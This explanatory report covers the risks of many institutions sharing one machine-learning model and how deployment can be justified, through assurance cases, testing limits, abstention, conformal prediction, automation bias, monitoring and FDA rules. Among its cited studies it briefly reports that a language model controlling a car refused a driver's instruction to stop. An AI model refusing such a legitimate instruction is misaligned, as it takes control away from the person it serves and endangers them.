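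In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) tested whether commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon fail on the same cases. They compared the share of cases that all three services in a test got wrong with the share expected if the errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the three error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the errors were independent, all three services would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than expected on all eleven datasets.

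These services came from different companies and had no known shared data or components, but their errors still coincided. This is partly because some cases are harder. On photos of faces, the services failed together more often when human labellers disagreed about the right answer. But they also failed together on some photos that people found easy, so difficulty explains only part of the overlap. Toups and colleagues could not test how much was due to shared data or components, because the companies published too little about their systems.

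In medicine, the alternative to a shared model is often a group of doctors with similar training. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 photos of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, both models failed together about 8 percentage points more often than would be expected if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often. The doctors' overlap didn't differ significantly by skin tone. The models were old and the skin-tone groups were small, but the result shows that joint failures can also vary between groups.

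Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, the most accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models tested are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but this pattern suggests that their remaining mistakes may overlap even more.

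A hospital that uses a second language model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects. Tests that use one model to grade another may miss errors for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

They also simulated hiring by firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

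### Updates by the supplier

A hospital that downloads an encoder can keep the same version for years, but one that rents a language model over the internet depends on the supplier, which may replace the model, change its safety filters or retire the version that the hospital tested. If many hospitals rent the same model, the supplier can change all of their systems on the same day.

The change can do harm even if the new model ranks patients equally well. In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, a 10% threshold detected 90% of cases and a 20% threshold detected 80%. Suppose a hospital uses the 10% threshold and an update halves every stated risk. The hospital now flags only patients whose stated risk would have been at least 20% before the update, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The AUC stays the same, and the supplier's published test results might too.

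Public records of such failures in hospitals and banks are hard to find, but Toups and colleagues documented an update to an Amazon service that classifies text as positive or negative. Between 2020 and 2021, the service's error rate on about 12,000 customer reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points, or 303 reviews. Their figures imply that the update corrected errors on about 670 reviews and introduced errors on about 370 others. It fixed 78 reviews that all three companies' services had misclassified, but it also created 78 new joint failures, which a customer who looked only at the average error rate would have missed.

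The same could happen to a group of patients. A hospital can guard against this by keeping a set of its own cases with known answers, testing every new version on them before use, and checking the results for each group. It needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Later sections cover regulators' rules on changes to approved models.

### Financial markets

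In markets, one institution's decision can affect the outcome of another's. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond and each fund's model gives a sell signal on one day in 20. If the models are independent, five or more funds sell on the same day about once in 60 years. If the funds share a model, all ten sell on one day in 20. Their combined selling pushes the price down, which may trigger more sell signals. Real funds read the same news, so they are never fully independent and the true difference would be smaller.

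The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives its Financial Policy Committee's view of these risks. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial stability in focus AI in the financial system* (2025), the committee looks at banks' and insurers' use of AI in their main financial decisions, the use of AI in markets, reliance on AI service providers, and cyberattacks. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* highlights the warning that AI could cause correlated behaviour. A flaw in a widely used credit model could also cause it, though more slowly than trading would. If the model understates defaults, as TabPFN-3 did on loan data, every bank that relies on it without recalibration sets aside too little for losses at the same time.

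By autumn 2026, supervisors seemed more worried about attacks and loss of control than about herding. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed models and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors were also concerned about dependence on outside technology providers, and a shared model matters most here. If one supplier is attacked or has an outage, a bank cannot easily switch to another the same day, especially if its competitors are all trying to switch too.

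These warnings concern what could happen and do not establish how often AI already leads banks to make the same trades. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying models from different companies would reduce the risk by less than a bank might hope. But their evidence comes from exam questions and job applications, and a bank's trading also depends on the bank's own instructions, data and limits.

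### Whether sharing makes things worse

A shared model may be much better than the separate ones it replaces, because more money and testing can go into it. In the spoken-digit results, the three services had an average error rate of 31.6%. If everyone had switched to the best one, the average would have fallen to 21.7%, but the share of recordings that no available service recognized correctly would have risen from 12.9% to 21.7%. A shared service would need an error rate below 12.9% to improve on both measures.

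The same comparison applies to lending. If separate lenders' errors were independent, a shared model would have to wrongly reject fewer than 0.1% of sound applicants to avoid leaving more of them without a loan, which is unrealistic. But lenders already use similar credit files, and an applicant with little credit history may be rejected by all of them. If all three lenders now reject the same 5% of sound applicants, a shared model that wrongly rejects 4% would both make fewer wrongful rejections and leave fewer sound applicants without a loan.

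*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether relying on one algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out of a whole market. Kim and colleagues found a benefit from sharing a model. When each simulated firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants received several offers, chose one and left the other jobs open. This is less reassuring for borrowers, because a lender that loses a customer to a competitor does not have to lend to someone it considers too risky.

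The same simulation gives firms a reason to avoid a single model. The simulated firms hired the best applicants when they used recent, accurate models from different companies. Among the language-model options, they did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that a shared algorithm carries risks even if conditions never change unexpectedly.

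For most patients, accuracy matters more than variety among hospitals' models. A patient scanned at one hospital usually gets one reading, so their chance of a missed tumour does not depend on which model other hospitals use. Variety helps when they seek a second opinion, but only if the second reader makes different mistakes.

Simultaneous failure is a stronger objection to shared models in finance than in medicine. Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of using a badly flawed model. On average, one bank is affected, whether or not they share a model. If the banks use separate models, the others can usually take over the affected bank's customers. But if they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected at once and none can take over another's customers. Hospitals could face a milder version of this problem if they all had to switch off a faulty model on the same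 day and did not have enough radiologists to do its work.

Faults are easier to find when institutions share a model, because they can pool their test results. In the earlier example, a hospital testing everyone who came in needed about 139,000 patients to estimate sensitivity in a small group. Twenty hospitals using the same model could test about 7,000 patients each, provided they used the same threshold and checked that their scanners did not produce different results.

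There is also good evidence that developers can correct a fault in the base model itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten pathology models further and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node images had grouped by hospital. After the extra training, which used no images from those hospitals, they grouped by whether the tissue contained cancer. The team works for a company, Waiv, which has released only two of the ten corrected models.

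*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that Waiv had not published its method by September 2026, and describes an open alternative. This method trains a model to give similar embeddings to images of the same spot of tissue under different stains and scanners. It raised the index for all seven models tested while training a set of weights less than 5% of each model's size. But calibration got worse for several of the models, so a hospital that relies on their stated probabilities would have to check those probabilities again.

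Correcting a base model does not repair the applications already built on the old version. A classifier trained on the old embeddings may not work properly with the new ones, so each developer has to retrain and test its product, and each hospital has to install the new version. If the supplier instead replaces a rented model for everyone, all users get the correction immediately, along with any new fault it introduces. A supplier could reduce this risk by giving the new version to a few hospitals first, while the rest keep the old one.

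Whether sharing a model is worse in a particular market depends mainly on how its error rate compares with the proportion of people whom all the separate models fail. Researchers can calculate both figures from existing benchmarks, as Toups and colleagues did, but a lender or hospital cannot calculate them from its own records because it does not see other institutions' decisions. A regulator could collect several lenders' decisions on the same applicants and compare the two figures for each group. It would also need to know how long faulty versions stay in use after a correction becomes available, since a shared flaw that takes two years to remove may do more harm than many separate ones.

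## What evidence can justify deployment

Even with good test results, a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs an argument that those results show the model is safe enough for a particular job. That argument can have gaps even if every result is correct. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies write this reasoning down in an assurance case, also known as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

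### An assurance case for an X-ray tool

An assurance case starts with a claim about safety and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those are enough to establish the main one. The case also lists the assumptions that have to hold.

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologists' queue. The tool consists of a foundation model's frozen encoder and a small classifier. The main claim could be that the tool is acceptably safe for ordering the queue of adult chest X-rays from the hospital's two types of scanner, provided that a radiologist reads every X-ray within four hours. A short case might look like this:

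| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tool detects at least 85% of collapsed lungs in every listed group | Results on the hospital's own X-rays, with each group's confidence interval entirely above 85% | The doctors' labels are right, and future patients resemble those in the test |
| It detects at least 85% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain | Separate results for those patients | Staff can tell from the image or record who had a drain |
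| Patients whose collapsed lung it misses do not wait dangerously long | Waiting times from a trial period | Radiologists keep to the four-hour limit on busy days |
| Staff would notice if the tool got worse | Regular checks by group, and a rehearsal with a deliberately weakened version | The supplier gives notice before changing the encoder |

The argument is that the tool does not diagnose patients, so it harms them mainly by changing when a radiologist reads their X-rays. This makes the third claim more important than it may seem. If the tool moves ten X-rays ahead of one showing a collapsed lung that it missed, and each takes five minutes to read, the patient with the collapsed lung waits 50 minutes longer than without the tool. The hospital therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed cases.

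Writing the case out helps find weak points. Suppose the tool detects 46 of 50 collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. That is 92%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 81%, so the second claim is unsupported. The hospital can collect more cases or use the tool only for patients for whom it has enough evidence.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) presents part of an assurance case for a car that takes spoken commands through a language model. It concludes that existing solutions leave the case incomplete. In the paper's tests of four models, some answers took many seconds, and one model refused an instruction to stop. An incomplete case like this is a good reason to delay deployment.

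Even a complete assurance case deserves some suspicion, because the people who write it usually want approval. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents often turn out to be wrong, and does not attribute the errors to bad intent. An independent reviewer who looks for ways the claim could be false is a useful check.

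### The six stages of AMLAS

A team at the University of York developed a method for building assurance cases for machine learning, which it calls AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the whole system and its setting, and decides which safety requirements the model has to meet. For a cancer-screening model, this depends partly on how closely an independent doctor checks its output.
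2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into measurable targets, such as a sensitivity and a false positive rate. It also lists the variation the model must cope with, including differences between patients and scanners.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what data it needs and collects three separate sets, for development, internal testing and final verification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure model whose training data came 93.6% from men. Labels matter as well: an eye model's errors fell by 30% after specialists settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.
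4. **Model learning.** The developers train the model, record the reasons for their choices and run the internal tests. In an eye-disease example, the model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of the specialists did so with 20.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the hospital's systems and tests it in realistic situations, perhaps first without acting on its output. It then monitors whether the assumptions still hold.

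Each stage produces part of the written argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a system that brakes for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process requires. This is a lot of paperwork for one component, but a hospital buying a tool can ask the vendor for most of it. A vendor that cannot supply the verification results probably did not do the verification.

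### Where foundation models strain the method

AMLAS focuses on models trained on a fixed, labelled dataset, mainly classifiers. It suits the small classifier in the X-ray tool well, the encoder less well, and a chatbot least.

The data stage is the first difficulty, because a hospital that buys an encoder cannot specify its training data and often cannot inspect it. Feakins and colleagues see this as a departure from normal practice in safety-critical industries, where a model's data is traced from collection to testing. The hospital can apply the stage to the classifier's data and record the encoder's history as unknown, but the argument then has to rely more on the hospital's tests.

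The supplier could try to assure the encoder in advance for everyone. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) doubt this approach, based on their experience with car parts. Even for an electric motor, the analysis becomes complex because it has to cover every arrangement, such as driving one wheel or a whole axle, and an encoder has far more possible uses.

Open-ended inputs make the second and fifth stages harder. A team can list the main ways chest X-rays vary, but patients can describe the same illness to a chatbot in too many ways to list. Twenty yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it includes a test result, make about a million combinations. Testers cannot cover them all or safely assume that the model will handle untested combinations like the tested ones. In the ChatGPT Health study, adding normal blood results to a message about an overdose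 made the crisis banner disappear.

Verification also requires unseen data, which is hard to guarantee when the base model may have trained on much of the internet. Suppose a medical test has 1,000 questions and 300 of them were in the training data. If the model gets all of those right and 80% of the others, it scores 86%, and nobody could tell from that score that its accuracy on unseen questions is 80%. Hospitals can avoid this problem by testing on their own unpublished cases, preferably ones recorded after the model's training ended.

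Finally, thousands of free-text answers are harder to mark than a classifier's output, so testers often use another language model as the grader. If the grader catches only 60% of dangerous answers, a system that gives ten dangerous answers in every thousand will appear to give six. Graders also tend to make the same mistakes as the models they mark, as the previous section described. Testers can estimate a grader's catch rate by having doctors write dangerous answers and mixing them in with the real ones. This is worth doing separately for each kind of danger, because a grader that catches wrong doses may overlook a missing warning.

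### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent cases contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases with no failures. Showing this separately for each of ten groups takes 30,000 cases per group, or 300,000 in total. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold together, the total rises to about 530,000. If the tester divides 30,000 cases equally between the ten groups, then even with no failures they can show only that each group's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

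These figures are optimistic. A single failure raises the number of cases required for one group from 30,000 to about 47,000. A model also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, it would complete 30,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time, and with a rate of 1 in 100,000, 74% of the time. If the error is a missed disease, only patients with the disease count toward the required number of cases. And if a model grader catches only 60% of failures, finding none in 30,000 cases supports an upper bound on the error rate of only 1 in 6,000.

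Engineers faced this problem long before foundation models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

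Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used records from six programs of how much each fix had reduced the failure rate, and projected the trend forwards. They estimated that, for each program, finding just the last fault that needed fixing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. They also didn't accept that several separately written programs could check one another, because nobody could show that the programs would fail independently.

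Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested quickly. Meeting the one-in-a-billion target would take over a million years of testing for software that receives ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for software that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. An X-ray tool is closer to the second case, because a computer can quickly run it on a hospital's whole archive. But somebody also has to establish whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the program, and for medical models, confirmed diagnoses are usually scarcer than computing time.

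Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the person has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for some time without failing, then on that evidence alone there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run that long again. Similarly, a system that has read 30,000 X-rays without a failure has an even chance of failing in the next 30,000. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours before failing, a person essentially has to believe that before the test begins.

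Other evidence could justify such a belief, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it usually adds little. Under their formula, if all n of a developer's previous products met the standard, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%, well short of near-certainty. The formula also applies only if the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful when a developer moves from a small classifier to a language model. A good record and a clean test together are only modestly more convincing than either alone.

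Their argument implies that after software is fixed or updated, the cases that the old version handled without failure no longer count in full, because the change may have introduced a new fault. It also implies that a hospital cannot simply rely on the failure-free record of a hospital with different patients, because reliability in one setting does not predict reliability in another.

### Which targets testing can reach

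Testing is still an option for most medical and financial uses, because few of them need one-in-a-billion reliability. The table applies the 3/n rule to some invented targets.

| Target for the error rate | Cases needed with no failure | Can testing show it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 mortgage files with a wrong income figure | 300 files | Yes, easily |
| At most 1 in 1,000 legitimate payments blocked, in each of ten groups | 30,000 payments | Yes, for a large payment firm |
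| At most 1 in 1,000 emergencies that a chatbot tells to stay at home | 3,000 emergencies, followed until diagnosis | Yes, with a large and expensive study |
| At most 1 in a million prescriptions with a fatal error | 3 million checked prescriptions | Hardly ever before use |
| At most 1 in 100 recessions in which a bank's model badly understates its losses | 300 recessions | No |

The bank cannot show that its model meets the recession target, however many loans it has. Borrowers default together in a recession, so a million loans from 2008 are closer to one independent case than to a million. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. By the same 95% bound, a model that would have been right in all of them could still fail in up to 22% of future ones. No test of the model can rule out this risk, so banks have to cover it with spare capital.

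Deployment is easier to justify in diagnosis. Littlewood and Strigini point out that surgery by humans often goes wrong, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Radiologists likewise miss a noticeable share of cases, and testing a model that reads X-rays on a few hundred cases per group can show whether it does better. Testing is much less able to rule out bizarre errors that no radiologist would make, so limiting that risk depends on safeguards that operate while the model is in use.

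### Abstention

A model can pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. This normally improves accuracy on the remaining cases, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that it can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups.

One of their examples was fluid around the lungs, where a model can use a chest tube as a shortcut, like the drains described earlier. A model that relies on the tube may be very confident when it misses fluid in a patient who has no tube. The invented figures below are for 1,000 patients, all with fluid.

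| | With a tube | Without a tube | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detected, if the model decides every case | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Cases it still decides after abstaining | 730 | 50 | 780 |
| Detected among those | 710 (97%) | 20 (40%) | 730 (94%) |

Abstention sends the cases where the model has low confidence to a doctor. Among patients with a tube, this removes 70 of the model's 90 mistakes. Among patients without a tube, the model made 30 of its 40 mistakes with high confidence, so they remain. Most of the cases removed from this group were ones the model had got right, so its accuracy on the rest of the group falls from 60% to 40%, even though its average accuracy across all patients improves.

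The patients without a tube may still be slightly better off overall. If doctors detect 90% of the cases passed to them, total misses in this group fall from 40 to 35. But misses fall much more among patients with a tube, from 90 to 37, even though these patients needed the safeguard least.

Jones and colleagues found such patterns in all five datasets, with varying severity. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%, and in the second-worst from 77% to 95%. On celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the X-rays, it rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others. Abstention helped every group once the researchers trained the models with group DRO, so it works best after a developer has closed most of the accuracy gap between groups.

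Foundation models have the same problem, and the choice of confidence score affects it. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three frozen models of images and text, each set to answer about 80% of cases. With the usual score, the difference between the scores of the model's two best options, the models answered the least-answered group of bird photos 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. Using only the best option's score cut this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised overall errors by about 2 points. On a second set of photos, the same change raised errors in the worst group by 5 to 7 points and did not reliably narrow the gap. These were everyday photos, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals, but they are a good reason to compare confidence scores on local data before choosing one.

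When a model passes cases to a person, how those cases are handled matters as much as which cases are passed on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the person decides these cases without the model's help, and that they may come disproportionately from under-represented groups. In lending, an applicant referred to a busy underwriter may wait weeks for an answer that others get at once. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns that an institution could deliberately use uncertainty as an excuse to put off people it would rather not serve. A lender should therefore report how often it refers applicants from each group and how long they wait.

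### Prediction sets

The lists of possible diagnoses described earlier are an alternative to declining to answer. Conformal prediction is a way of deciding how long each list should be, and it works with any model that gives probabilities. For 90% coverage, the steps are:

1. Set aside patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on, for example 999 of them.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model found the right answer unlikely.
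3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off. This holds even for a poor model, which produces longer lists.

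The guarantee applies to the average across all patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to group A and 100 to group B. If the list includes the right diagnosis for 830 patients in group A (92%) and 70 in group B (70%), it does so for 900 patients overall, which meets the 90% guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives a similar illustration for skin disease, with coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for the 5% of patients who are Black.

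An overall coverage target protects small groups least. If a group makes up a share π of patients and the method may miss a share α overall, the group's coverage can fall short of the target by up to α(1 − π)/π. With a 90% target, a group that contains half the patients is guaranteed at least 80% coverage and one that contains a fifth at least 50%, but for a group of a tenth or less, coverage could be zero.

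In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortfalls in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where the output is a range for each future test result instead of a list. They chose the group at highest risk for each of nine traits and tested two models on two collections of patients. Standard methods fell short for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations. With one cut-off for everyone, the average shortfall was 6.1 percentage points in groups defined by genetic risk or severity of illness. It was zero in groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although some of these groups did have shortfalls, including about 5 points for people aged 80 or over. An audit limited to demographic traits could easily have missed the patients with the least reliable forecasts.

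Setting a separate cut-off for each group can improve coverage, but only if the group has enough patients. With n patients in a group, the highest coverage a finite range can guarantee is n/(n + 1), so a 95% target takes at least 19. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate cut-offs meant to give 95% coverage gave 58%. Zhong and colleagues raised this to 93% by pooling data and keeping each group's range at least as wide as the general one. These percentages are rough because the group had only 45 test visits.

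Better coverage also makes predictions less specific. For patients with the most severe dementia scores, raising coverage from 83% to the 90% target doubled the width of the ranges. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes the same trade-off in hospital records, where several methods improve coverage in sensitive groups by producing much larger sets. A wider range reflects the model's uncertainty more accurately, but a doctor may not be able to act on a list of eight diagnoses. In that case the hospital has learned that the model isn't useful for this group, which is better than finding out from a missed diagnosis.

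### Human review

Many assurance cases rely on a person to catch the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues say such a case must account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. Trials that deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice suggest this effect is large.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 80% of the time and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%.

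In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a fault closer to the ones in this report. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose written cases of breathing failure, some with help from a model that had a built-in shortcut, such as predicting pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Accuracy was 73% without a model and 11 points lower with this model. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model barely helped, leaving accuracy 9 points lower than without a model.

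Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received advice without errors.

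None of these trials involved real patients, and doctors may be more careful when a mistake has consequences. But the errors were far more frequent than they would be in a good product, and people tend to check less when a tool is nearly always right.

Automation bias matters most for groups on which the model performs worst. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10% of cases. With the model's help, they detect every case it flags but miss half of those it wrongly clears. If the model misses 10% of cases, the radiologists and the model together miss 5%, and patients benefit. In a group where the model misses 40%, they miss 20%, twice as many as the radiologists alone. So a hospital cannot cite human review as a safeguard for a group without measuring how the doctors and the model perform together on that group.

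Hospitals can reduce the problem by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's, though this loses much of the time the model saves. They can also mix in X-rays with known answers to check whether staff are still paying attention. Neither is possible for live card payments, where a person gets involved only after a customer complains.

### How long a failure stays hidden

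The remaining safeguard is to monitor the model in use and stop it if it fails. How well this works depends on how quickly people notice failures, and failures that affect small groups often take months or years to notice.

Suppose a hospital reads 50,000 chest X-rays a year, and 2% of them, or 1,000, show a certain disease. A group that makes up 5% of the patients has 50 of these cases. An update then lowers the model's sensitivity in this group from 90% to 70% but does not change it for other patients.

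Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%. A hospital that watches only this figure needs about 5,700 cases, or nearly six years, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it tracks the group separately and investigates when it finds six or more misses in 25 cases, it has the same chance in six months. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the group would take about a year and a half.

A missed cancer can take a year or more to come to light, which lengthens the delay. A hospital that tracks 20 groups with the same rule will also get more than one false alarm a year, and a stricter rule to reduce false alarms would slow detection. Monitoring, like testing, cannot catch very rare errors, because an error that affects 1 in 10,000 cases would turn up in this group about once in 200 years.

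Lenders wait longer than payment firms to learn whether a model's predictions were correct. Customers usually dispute a fraudulent payment within weeks or months, but a mortgage borrower may take years to default, and by then the lender may have made thousands more loans with the same model.

Some warning signs appear sooner. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking whether new inputs still resemble the training data, which can reveal a new scanner on its first day. The share of patients flagged is also known immediately. In the earlier example of an update that halved every stated risk, this share fell from 27% to 17%. Staff could detect a change of that size within about 110 X-rays, or just over two weeks for the group above. But the share flagged is a poor guide to missed disease. If the false positive rate is 10%, the drop in sensitivity from 90% to 70% would lower the share flagged only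 from 11.6% to 11.2%.

Pooling results is the most effective way to shorten the wait. Across 20 such hospitals, the group's 25 cases would arrive in about nine days instead of six months. The hospitals would need an agreement to share data. The supplier is often best placed to organise this, but it also has a commercial reason not to examine the results too closely.

A hospital can work out the harm from the delay before it deploys the model. If the drop takes six months to detect and each missed case takes another three months to come to light, about seven or eight more patients in the group will have a missed diagnosis than if the model had kept working. That number belongs in the assurance case, next to the number of patients the model is expected to help. If it is too high for the disease in question, the hospital can have doctors diagnose the group without the model until it has more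 evidence, or use the model but have radiologists read a sample of the group's X-rays without it so that failures come to light sooner.

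## What medical regulators require

Developers have to show that a device is safe and works for its intended use, but neither US device law nor the EU's AI Act sets a minimum sensitivity that a model must reach in every patient group. Regulators are starting to ask for results by group, though several of the documents that discuss groups and worst cases are not binding.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Effect |
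|---|---|---|
| US device law | Binding | Most software that reads scans or advises patients on treatment needs FDA authorisation |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (January 2025) | Not binding | Recommends reporting results by group |
| FDA guidance on decision support (January 2026) | Not binding | Leaves more software for doctors without FDA review |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI (August 2026) | Sets no policy | Suggests testing repeatability and performance across groups |
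| EU device law | Binding | Requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Law, but not yet applicable | Will require representative data, bias checks and human oversight |
| AI Act's rule on sensitive data | In force | Allows the use of data such as ethnicity in bias tests |

### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product and not in another.

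In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

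Tools that read X-rays or tell patients how much insulin to take do not qualify for this exemption. A language model that suggests treatments to doctors might qualify if the doctors can check its reasoning. This is hard to guarantee because a model's explanation can leave out details that changed its decision, as the loan audits showed.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It previously treated software that gives one recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This is an enforcement decision, so the FDA could reverse it without a new law. Meanwhile, a hospital may be buying a tool whose results no regulator has checked for any group of patients.

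The FDA has also widened its exemption for wellness products, but its treatment of AI tools that count as devices has not changed, according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive. General consumer chatbots remain largely outside the FDA's oversight, though Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The missed asthma emergencies described earlier support her concern, and stricter rules for devices would not address such failures unless the FDA also treated these chatbots as devices.

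### Clearance and later changes

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and there are three main routes to market:

- In a 510(k), the developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Most AI devices use this route.
- In a De Novo request, the developer of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device shows that it is reasonably safe and effective. Later devices can use it as a predicate.
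- Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials.

The 510(k) route is a weak way to enforce equal performance across groups, because the new device has no group results to match if nobody tested the predicate by group. The FDA can still ask for results by group.

The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools, including the X-ray report drafters from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary. The status gives developers faster feedback and review but does not allow them to sell the product.

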